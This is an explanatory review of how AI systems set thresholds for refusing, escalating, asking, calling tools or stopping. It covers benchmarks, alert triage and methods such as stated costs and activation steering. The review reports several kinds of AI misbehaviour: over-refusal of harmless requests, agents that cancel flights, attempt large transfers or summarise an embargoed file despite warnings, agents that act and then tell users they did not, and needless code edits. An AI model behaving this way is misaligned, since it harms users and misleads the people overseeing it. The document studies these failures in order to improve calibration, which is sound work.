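Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who first reviewed the tweets with the highest combination of hate score and early engagement, such as likes and replies. This order takes account of the harm a miss would do, since a hateful tweet with a larger audience harms more people. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers conclude that hate speech stayed online because of Twitter's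 spending choices rather than technical limits.

About 1,000 moderators could have prevented most of the engagement with hateful tweets in German, but a similar result in Arabic would have required at least ten times as many. A single review threshold for all languages would therefore overload some teams and leave others with spare time.

### Refusals

A chatbot also needs a threshold for refusing requests, which training helps set and the system prompt can move. Testing for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, became standard with XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) and OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2025). XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also contains 200 unsafe requests, so testers can measure how well a model tells the two kinds apart as well as where it sets its threshold.

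Gupta and Tanwisuth measured both in their study of system prompts. They wrote 72 prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each priority had three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level. They analysed refusals in ten open models, using 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones.

More detailed prompts made models more willing to refuse but hardly changed their discrimination. The refusal rates in this table are what the average d′ and c imply:

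| Detail of the system prompt | d′ | c for refusing | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a priority | 2.36 | 0.51 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Adds specific conditions | 2.35 | 0.44 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Adds a rule for uncertain cases | 2.41 | 0.36 | 80% | 5.8% |

Whether the prompt stressed answering or refusing had a larger effect on the criterion. At a typical d′ of 2.4, switching from stressing answering to stressing refusing would raise the share of safe requests refused from 4.0% to 6.7%. By the cost rule, this is equivalent to multiplying the weight of a harmful answer, relative to a needless refusal, by about 1.8. A developer who considers harmful answers ten times as bad as the current threshold implies would need a much larger shift.

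The priority also affected d′ slightly. It averaged 2.46 with prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 with prompts that told models to rely on evidence. The differences between models were much larger, as these examples show:

| | d′ | Error rate on each kind of request at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.08 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.14 | 6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.02 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.88 | 7% |
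| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.79 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.98 | 31% |

Current commercial models therefore seem to distinguish safe from unsafe requests fairly well, and much better than some older open models. Their order in the table is uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only about 30 requests. In a comparison of all 13 models on the same 28 requests, eight of which were unsafe, the system prompt still affected the criterion more than it affected d′.

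Replies that asked for clarification or offered a safe alternative counted as not refusing, and about a third of all replies asked for clarification. Both can be good responses to an unsafe request, but counting them this way makes a model look reluctant to refuse. The positive criteria therefore do not mean that models often helped with harmful requests. The classification was also imperfect. A small Llama model classified most of the replies without seeing the requests, and a person who checked 105 replies agreed with the final label for 69% of them.

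### Security alerts

In a security operations centre, analysts decide which alerts from automatic detectors to investigate. An alert they dismiss may never be looked at again. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts recorded on a company network during a four-day attack. Of these, 225 came from the attack. The model could search the surrounding records before it escalated or dismissed an alert.

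Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising the investigation. The best was also the simplest, in which the model made a few searches and then decided. Another method, Self-Refine, had the model review its own decision. The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them. AIDA also requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the five common methods do. The error counts below follow from the published rates:

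| | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | d′ | c for escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few searches, then a decision | 91 | 1 | 3.3 | +1.4 |
| Self-Refine, before review | 109 | 8 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Self-Refine, after review | 115 | 65 | 1.5 | +0.8 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 4.1 | +0.2 |

With the simplest method, GPT-4.1 had good discrimination but an extremely high threshold for escalating. It behaved as if a needless escalation were about 25 times as bad as a missed attack, although this estimate is rough because it depends on a single false alarm. Self-Refine's review lowered the threshold, but most of the additional escalations were of harmless alerts, so discrimination got worse.

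AIDA improved both the threshold and discrimination (d′). If the simplest method had kept its d′ and lowered its threshold until it raised as many false alarms as AIDA, its hit rate would have risen from 60% to about 86%. AIDA reached 97%, so the lower threshold accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement in hit rate.

The models missed some attacks because they dismissed alerts when their searches found nothing. In ReAct, one of the five common methods, each search result guides the next search. Models using it dismissed 99% of attack alerts when their searches found no records, and 30% when they found some. Across all five methods, the models dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing. Of these, 211 (18%) were attacks, the same share as among all the alerts, so a failed search gave no sign that an alert was harmless. Dismissing all 1,148 would be better than escalating them only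 if a missed attack were less than 4.4 times as bad as a needless escalation.

In one respect, the test is easier than the work of a real centre. Two of the detection rules, both for failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would therefore catch 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The models had no access to this information in advance, but the results may not carry over to attacks that look more like ordinary activity.

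Attacks are also much rarer in most centres. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 alerts are real and the error rates stay the same. GPT-4.1 with the simplest method would miss 40 attacks and escalate about 10 harmless alerts, while AIDA would miss 3 and escalate about 116. Fewer than half of AIDA's escalations would be real attacks, but it would still be the better choice if missing an attack were more than about three times as bad as escalating a harmless alert.

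Tests with few alerts are a poor measure of performance at such base rates. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared models on two public datasets with a total of 55 real and 80 false alerts. GPT-5 missed three real alerts and escalated no false ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one and escalated seven. On the larger dataset their accuracies were 98% and 96%, which doesn't show that the models tended to make opposite errors.

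GPT-5 raised no false alarms in 80 cases, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. At that rate, if only 1% of alerts were real, four out of five of its escalations could be false.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detection systems in a simulated company network. To reflect what a team of analysts could handle, Canale counted the attacks each system found before it exceeded ten false alarms a day. A set of simple detection rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%.

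A language model that checked the alerts removed 90% of the false ones, but also removed 31% to 44% of the attacks it saw. If we treat these as ordinary error rates, its d′ was about 1.4 to 1.8 and its criterion for keeping an alert was +0.4 to +0.6. These estimates are approximate because Canale counted an attack as lost only when no alert about it remained.

Whether such a filter is worth using depends on the analysts' capacity. If they can handle ten false alarms a day, a filter that removes 90% of false alarms lets the detectors raise 100. But the filter also removes some real attacks, and to make up for them the detectors must find 1.4 to 1.8 times as many attacks at 100 false alarms a day as they do at ten. A fixed limit on false alarms is harder to meet in a larger network. When Canale made the simulated network ten times as large without allowing more false alarms, the share of attacks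 found halved.

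## Agents that must act, ask or hand over

At each step, an agent can rely on what it already knows, call a tool, ask the user, stop, or hand the decision to a person. A tool call usually takes a few seconds and a little money. A question interrupts someone and may delay the work for hours until they reply. Acting without checking adds no delay or expense if the agent is right, but some mistakes are impossible to undo.

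Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and the next flight is full, the user is stranded, which we count as a loss of 500. Asking the user to confirm the plan first counts as a loss of 10, so the agent should ask if the chance of a full flight exceeds 10/500, or 2%. If it can look up the free seats itself for a loss of 1, it should do so when that chance is above 0.2%. But if the airline would restore the old booking for a fee that counts as a loss of 20, asking would be worthwhile only above 50%. The right threshold therefore depends on what else the agent could do and on whether it can reverse its mistake.

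### The accuracy at which a model hands over

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the threshold at which eight models from four families hand a decision over to a person. The models predicted real outcomes: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. In the first turn, the model predicted the outcome and gave its reason in one sentence. In the second, it chose whether to implement that prediction or escalate to a person.

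This choice depends on the model's threshold and on how accurate it believes it is. To separate the two, the researchers gave the model an accuracy figure with each case but no costs. For example, the prompt might say that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. That accuracy is the model's implicit threshold, and a low value means the model readily acts alone.

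The last column below follows from the cost rule. It shows how many times as costly as a handover a mistake would have to be for the threshold to be right:

| | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
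| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line still predicts escalation in more than half of cases when accuracy is perfect, which can't be justified however harmful a mistake would be.

Neither size nor family predicts the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better predictions could also get far fewer handovers, even with the same instructions.

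The thresholds are approximate. Every model escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher, but several did so unevenly, so a straight line fits their results poorly. The method also assumes that each model acts as if the stated accuracy is correct. A model that treated the accuracy as lower than stated would look more cautious than it is.

The threshold also seems to depend on the subject. In another test, six of the models predicted whom people would save in dilemmas about self-driving cars. Qwen3.5-9B was right 61% of the time, above its usual threshold, but still escalated 68% of the dilemmas.

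To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers repeated the main test without the accuracy figure. If a model escalated 30% of cases both without the figure and when the stated accuracy was 85%, they took 85% as its self-estimate. The self-estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%.

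A model can estimate its accuracy well on average and still be far off on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

The self-estimates did not predict the thresholds either. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, and was also one of the two most cautious models. Correcting its overconfidence without changing its threshold would make it hand over even more often.

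### Needless and missing tool calls

Tool calls take less effort than handovers, and models often make them when they could answer directly. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this with a test called When2Tool. Some of its tasks are easy to solve without a tool, such as naming the capital of France, while others are nearly impossible without one, such as multiplying numbers in the trillions or looking up an invented historical event. They tested six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

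Whether a tool call is needless depends on the model as well as the task. With a neutral prompt, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of such tasks without a tool. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the same tasks, but fewer of these were needless, because it could solve only 37% of easy tasks without a tool.

Telling the models that tools were expensive removed useful calls along with useless ones. Averaged over the six models, calls fell by 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, while accuracy fell by 6 and 11 percentage points. Accuracy therefore fell almost three times as much per call removed on hard tasks as on easy ones. A higher threshold for calling would have this effect if the models' decisions to call a tool were only weakly related to whether they needed it.

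The models' hidden states contained better information. A linear probe on these states predicted whether a model would fail without a tool, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUC was still at least 0.83 among tasks of the same difficulty level, so the probe was not just detecting how hard the task looked.

A model can also call tools too often on simple tasks and too rarely on longer ones. On tasks with three linked steps, Llama 3.3 70B made 985 calls in 450 tasks and got 62% right. When the prompt made tool use mandatory, it made 1,243 calls and got 78% right. Telling it to use tools sparingly also raised its accuracy, to 68%, so some of its original calls were probably unhelpful.

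A test therefore has to count both needless tool calls and missed ones. Counting only the needless ones would favour a model like gemma-2-9b, which rarely called the tool in When2Call even when it should have.

### Asking when information is missing

Before asking a question, an agent has to notice that it lacks something. QuestBench tests this in its simplest form. In the version Dong and colleagues used, a model reads a problem and indicates whether it already has enough information to solve it. In practice, an agent may be able to notice a gap only after it has started work.

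In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such gaps by removing or obscuring three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without saying how short a quick stop is. The agent could ask a simulated person, who supplied the missing information only if the question was about one of the gaps.

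The table shows both kinds of error, along with the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

| | Gaps never asked about | Questions that hit no gap | Solved with full information | Solved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 91% | 39% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | |
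| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 48% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 53% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% | 74% | 69% | 9% |

On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 missed about twice as many gaps as Opus 4.6, but the same share of its questions were needless. Lowering its threshold for asking would therefore not be enough for GPT-5.4 to match Opus, because it would probably add needless questions too. Opus was much worse at choosing its questions in the programming tasks, so this skill does not carry over reliably between kinds of work.

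The success rates are low partly because the agent has to close every gap. An agent that asked about each gap with a probability of 61%, independently of the others, would close all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time.

Most gaps also became apparent only during the work. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the databases, but about 11% when it could only read the tasks. An agent that decides only at the start whether it needs help would miss most of them.

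The figures for needless questions are less certain. A Llama model judged whether each question matched a gap in the task's information, and it rejected questions about anything else, even sensible ones. Every task also had gaps, so the test does not measure how often an agent interrupts someone when nothing is missing.

### Stopping when a task should not go ahead

Sometimes the right decision is to do nothing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in an earlier test of 35,000 unanswerable questions, AbstentionBench, neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem of models answering when they should abstain. An agent that fails to abstain can do more damage than a chatbot because it may delete a file or send a payment.

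Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing recipient, a broken tool or a contradiction between two records, so the agent should refuse or ask. To pass it, the agent must both hold back and tell the user that something is wrong.

These are the results for the newest model from each of four developers. The response for d′ and c is stopping, and two of the rates of needless stopping follow from these values:

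| | Fails to stop | Stops needlessly | Both tasks right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 6% | 59% | 2.06 | +0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 19% | 59% | 1.73 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 9% | 53% | 1.78 | +0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57% | 8% | 37% | 1.32 | +0.76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 got the same share of pairs right but had very different thresholds. If half of all tasks contained a reason to stop, Opus would be the better choice as long as a missed stop was at least as bad as a needless one. If only 5% did, a missed stop would have to be at least about 18 times as bad. Opus would still be the better choice in the flight example, where a mistake was 50 times as bad as a question.

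The first column overstates how often the agents did harm. Across all 17 models, Liu and colleagues classify about 18% of the runs that called for stopping as silent halts, in which the agent took no harmful action but did not explain the problem. In another 2.6% of runs, the agent acted and then told the user that it had not. These cases are especially dangerous because the user has no reason to check for damage.

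The cost rule sets a lower threshold for stopping when a mistake is harder to reverse, but the models stopped at about the same rate whether or not a task would change anything. They stopped correctly in 59% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, and 62% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5 million from an account holding less than $5,000, and failed only because the balance was too low.

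In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only in the result of a tool call. In 74% of failures on these tasks, the warning had already appeared. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents usually failed because they did not comply with warnings, not because they missed them. But a model can receive a warning without recognising it. One record placed a person on foot at two points 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models examined questioned it. GPT-5.4 noted that a file was under embargo and then summarised it anyway, and only this second kind of failure suggests a misplaced threshold.

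Newer models do not always have better thresholds. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of task apart, hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), but the criterion for stopping rose from +0.49 to +0.76, so V4 Pro stopped less often. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78, but the criterion also rose, from +0.13 to +0.47. As a result, GPT-5.5 failed to stop somewhat more often, even though it told the tasks apart better.

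The software that runs the agent also matters. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own agent software to an open alternative, it stopped correctly in 92% of cases, up from 79%, but completed only 70% of the tasks it should have, down from 76%. The service supplying the model also changed, which may explain part of the difference.

Coding agents have a similar difficulty with bugs that someone has already fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of such bugs, and the agents made needless changes to working code in 35% to 65% of cases. Their threshold for editing looks too low in these cases, but some agents also failed to edit code that still needed fixing. When a previous attempt had fixed the bug only partly or incorrectly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in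 77%.

Sonnet edited 35% of the correct programs and only 29% of the faulty ones, which gives a d′ slightly below zero. The faulty programs came from a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is not exact. Still, no threshold for editing would have helped much, because the agents could barely tell a finished repair from a failed one.

### Why the threshold should change during a task

A fixed threshold makes sense only if a mistake does the same harm at every step. Suppose a task has ten steps that each take 1 unit of work, and asking a question takes 2. The agent discovers mistakes only at the end, and then has to redo everything from the faulty step onwards. A mistake at step 1 wastes 10 units, so the agent should ask if the chance of one exceeds 20%. A mistake at step 6 wastes only 5, so the threshold rises to 40%. But if the last step is an irreversible payment, and an error there is as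 bad as losing 200 units of work, the threshold for asking falls to 1%.

An agent also learns how well it is doing as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a model that keeps updating its chance of success and can hand the task to a stronger model before finishing. Suppose the model succeeds on 60% of tasks, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and then shows a sign of trouble, such as an uncertain choice of word, that is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones. The sign halves the odds, which lowers the chance of success to 43%. After three such signs, the chance is 16%. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. If they tend to occur together, it counts some of the same evidence twice.

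At the last step, the model should hand over if its chance of success is below

q − γ / L,

where q is the chance that the stronger model succeeds, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. In Shaikh's simulation these were 0.9, 0.15 and 1, which gives a threshold of 75%.

Before the last step, the model can also continue and decide later. Each of the 40 steps in the simulation carried a penalty of only 0.002, so waiting for more evidence lost almost nothing. The best threshold was therefore between 2% and 8% until the final step, when it jumped to 75%. When the penalty was ten times as large, the best threshold was close to 100% for the first 20 steps, because handing over at once avoided the penalties for the remaining steps. It then fell to about 20% near the end.

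A rule that ignored the value of waiting, and compared handing over now only with finishing the task alone, handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the best changing threshold, and incurred a higher penalty. However, a constant threshold tuned on the simulated tasks was right 95.8% of the time, with the same penalty as the best changing threshold. Every step in the simulation carried the same penalty and none was irreversible, which suits a constant threshold better than the conditions in the ten-step example do.

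Confident errors are a more serious problem. Shaikh changed the simulation so that some failing attempts produced the same signals as successful ones. As the share of failures with these misleading signals rose from 0% to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, because the attempts that most needed help looked successful. A higher threshold could not catch these failures without also handing over successful attempts with the same signals.

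Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 real programming tasks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. A statistical model estimated the smaller model's chance of success from running averages of its uncertainty. Early in an answer, the estimate was no better than guessing (AUC 0.51), but by the end it had reached 0.76. Partway through, failing answers briefly looked at least as confident as successful ones. The running estimate held steady then because it retained the earlier evidence. An agent that hands over early saves work but has to decide on weaker evidence.

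With a constant threshold, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. This raised accuracy from 62% to 75%, and the two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone. The token comparison makes the method look more efficient than it is, because it counts tokens from both models equally even though the larger model uses more compute for each one. Handing over to a person would cost much more. Even a perfect rule for handing over would have left 43 of the small model's 97 failures unsolved, because the larger model failed on those tasks too.

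## Changing the threshold without retraining

A developer who finds that a model escalates too often or too rarely can try to correct this without changing the model's weights. The simplest way is to state in the prompt how bad each kind of mistake would be. The developer can also ask the model only for a probability and let a program decide, or steer the model's hidden state while it runs.

### Stating the costs

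DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as handing the decision to a person. At that ratio, a model should act alone only when its accuracy exceeds 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the 75% rule:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, least reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
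| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen hardly used the stated costs unless it could reason. OpenAI does not let users switch off GPT-5-mini's reasoning completely, which may be why stating the costs helped that model even at the lowest reasoning setting.

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen. It made the model's predictions more accurate, but the model also handed over fewer of them and kept many it should have handed over. Suppose reasoning raises the chance that a prediction is right from 60% to 70%, and the model should still hand it over. If the prompt doesn't mention costs, the model has no information showing that 70% is too low.

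Reasoning can also make a model more likely to act without improving its judgement. In the FlipAct test, Dong and colleagues found that reasoning made all four models with up to 4 billion parameters better at telling helpful actions from harmful ones. None of the six larger models improved significantly at this, but three of them became significantly more likely to act. Qwen3.5-27B rejected using a rivet gun on a joint that was coming apart, but accepted it after reasoning. The shift helped because the model had been approving too few actions, but it would worsen the decisions of a model that already acts too readily.

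The handover test was fairly easy, because the prompt also included the accuracy of predictions for similar cases. The models mostly had to compare that figure with 75%, but GPT-5-mini still got about one decision in eight wrong.

In their work on revealed costs, Yamin and colleagues set a harder task, in which the models had to estimate a patient's risk themselves. The prompt stated the costs of a missed disease, a false diagnosis and a deferral. The researchers inferred the cost ratios the models had applied from their decisions, then measured how far these had moved towards the requested ratios on a logarithmic scale. If a model's ratio starts at 2 and the requested ratio is 8, 4 is halfway and 16 is an overshoot.

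The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. The ratio moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and an even larger share for DeepSeek-R1.

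The benefit of stating the costs depended mainly on how well a model adopted them. The reduction in harm correlated more strongly with the ratios the models applied (0.91) than with the ratios requested (0.56). A developer who asks for a ratio of 10 therefore needs to check which ratio the model applies. If it applies a less extreme one, requesting a more extreme ratio could make up the difference, but responses varied so much that the developer would have to measure the shortfall for each task.

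A prompt can also change how often a model escalates without making it follow the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

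Even with the added line, the models did not seem to follow the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless their confidence changed. One model did this on 40% of questions.

The models failed even when they did not have to estimate their own confidence. In a separate test, Moon showed them a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

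Larger models respond more to thresholds and penalties stated in the prompt, but not reliably. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain only below 10% confidence, it still abstained on 47% of questions. Mohamadi and colleagues describe frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states a penalty for errors. In medical triage, however, GPT-5.4 followed stated costs closely.

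### Letting a program decide

A program always applies the threshold it is given. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores of ten models by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, every score rose, by 0.31 to 0.69 on the penalty-adjusted scale. Much of the gain came from answering fewer questions.

The question that asks a model for a probability should leave out the costs, as it should when measuring a threshold. When Yamin and colleagues included the costs, the probabilities from three of the four models captured less of the information about the patients that the same models' decisions reflected.

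*TypedBench* (2026) describes a class of newer models, including JEV, that directly return a probability for each answer option. These probabilities still need checking against real outcomes.

If the probabilities are inaccurate but rank the cases well, a cut-off chosen on local cases can compensate. Suppose a clinic has a model that reports one of four risk levels, and follows up 1,000 daytime patients to see which of them had emergencies. It later does the same for a night service, where emergencies are four times as common relative to harmless complaints:

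| Risk stated by the model | Harmless complaints | Emergencies by day | Emergencies at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 396 | 4 (1%) | 16 (4%) |
| 20% | 288 | 12 (4%) | 48 (14%) |
| 40% | 160 | 40 (20%) | 160 (50%) |
| 70% | 50 | 50 (50%) | 200 (80%) |

(The percentages in brackets are the true risks.)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the clinic should refer patients whose true risk exceeds 9.1%. By day, the model overstates every risk. Applying the 9.1% cut-off to its stated risks would refer everyone except the lowest-risk group, with 498 needless referrals and 4 missed emergencies. That is as bad as 538 needless referrals. In the clinic's own records, a 30% cut-off on the stated risk does better, with 210 needless referrals and 16 missed emergencies, which is as bad as 370 needless referrals.

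The clinic can choose this cut-off without knowing why the model overstates risk, but it needs enough labelled cases. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses a statistical test to choose a cut-off so that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among the answers a model gives on its own stays below a target. For a 5% target, the model must answer at least 59 independent test cases above the cut-off without error, and for a 1% target, at least 299. Any errors raise the number of cases needed.

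### When the cases change

The guarantee in *ThinkJev* covers only new cases from the same distribution as the test cases, and the night service's patients come from a different one. The model still reports the same risk for the same symptoms, but 14% of the patients it rates at 20% risk have emergencies at night, so the clinic should refer them. Keeping the daytime cut-off of 30% would miss 64 emergencies, at a cost of 850, while lowering it to include this group would cost 658.

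If only the share of emergencies has changed, the clinic can correct the cut-off without new labels. By day, the odds of an emergency in the 20% group are 12 to 288, or 1 to 24. Multiplying them by four gives odds of 1 to 6, which is a probability of 14%, as in the table. This correction fails if patients also describe their symptoms differently, or have conditions on which the model is less accurate.

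Moon found a similar failure with real questions. The models judged whether their own answers were right, and a statistical correction adjusted those judgements to match how often the answers were right. When the correction was based on the same set of questions as the test, an external cut-off of 50% clearly did better than the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain". At 75%, the advantage was uncertain. When the correction was based on trivia questions and the test used a different collection, covering both obscure and famous subjects, the 75% cut-off did worse than the prompt.

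Language can have the same effect. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent three commercial models 1,000 requests for a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. The models had to choose which of 59 things the user wanted. A program accepted the choice if its probability was at least 90% and otherwise passed the request to a person. For a question about the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but the probabilities of its choices were 98%, 52% and 30%. The program would accept only the English version.

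| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests accepted | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Swahili requests accepted | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| English lead when both versions are correct | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Same lead after translation into English | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |

(The leads are averages over the 50 other languages.)

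In an earlier sample of 150 requests, gpt-6-luna's gap between English and Swahili was even larger, at 31 points. At most 8.2% of accepted requests were wrong in any language, so the single threshold mainly caused over-escalation. Speakers of languages other than English more often had to wait for a person when the model already had the right answer.

A lower threshold can cause the opposite problem. In the smaller sample, Yao and colleagues chose a threshold of 74%, which kept errors on English requests within 5%. On new requests, errors exceeded 5% in 12 of the 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian.

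Yao and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate in all of them, but the program still accepted 17 to 19 percentage points more of the English requests than of the others on average. Models are often less accurate in other languages, and their confidence separates right from wrong answers less well, so the program has to reject more requests to reach the same error rate. Translating the requests into English first reduced this gap to between 7 and 14 points, because it changed what the models had to judge as well as the threshold.

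Fitting the thresholds also takes many labels. With 300 labelled requests per language, a test like the one in *ThinkJev* could guarantee an error rate below 5%, at 90% confidence, in 63% of attempts for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and only 11% for OpenAI's.

### Steering the hidden state

Activation steering moves the threshold inside the model. Dong and colleagues took the hidden states of five open models about 60% of the way through their layers and fitted a direction that separated the questions each model answered Yes from those it answered No. They then added this direction to the hidden state while the model worked on When2Call, the test of when to call a tool. For each model, they used the strength that made it readiest to call while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value. Half of the 600 requests needed a tool:

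| | Call rate before | Call rate after | c before | c after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.60 | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.47 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.5 points |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.24 | 0.29 | +0.78 | +0.59 | +0.2 points |
| Mistral-24B | 0.37 | 0.55 | +0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 points |
| phi-4 | 0.57 | 0.59 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 points |

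Steering made all five models call tools more often, but accuracy changed by less than four points. Qwen3-8B, for example, was already somewhat too ready to call tools, so steering it further in that direction caused more errors than it fixed. It gained nine necessary calls and lost two, but it also added 21 needless calls and removed only one. In one of the needless calls, the user had asked for a temperature reading without giving a time span, and the model made one up.

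The evidence that the direction itself caused the shift is strong for three of the five models. In Qwen3-8B, gemma-2-9b and Mistral-24B, the shift was at least three times as large as with random directions of the same size. In Qwen3.5-27B, the shift was no larger than with random directions. In phi-4, it did not hold up when Dong and colleagues chose the strength on one half of the requests and tested it on the other.

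The direction also does not control caution in general. When the researchers refitted it using questions about whether an action would be unwise, the new direction was almost unrelated to the original in three of the four models they checked and pointed partly the opposite way in the fourth.

The right direction to push depends on the task, because the same model may be too reluctant on one test and too ready on another. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of adjusting the five models on up to five tests, which made 25 combinations:

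| | Combinations | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer towards acting | 25 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Choose the steering from 50 labelled examples | 25 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Choose an answer-word bias from 50 labelled examples | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

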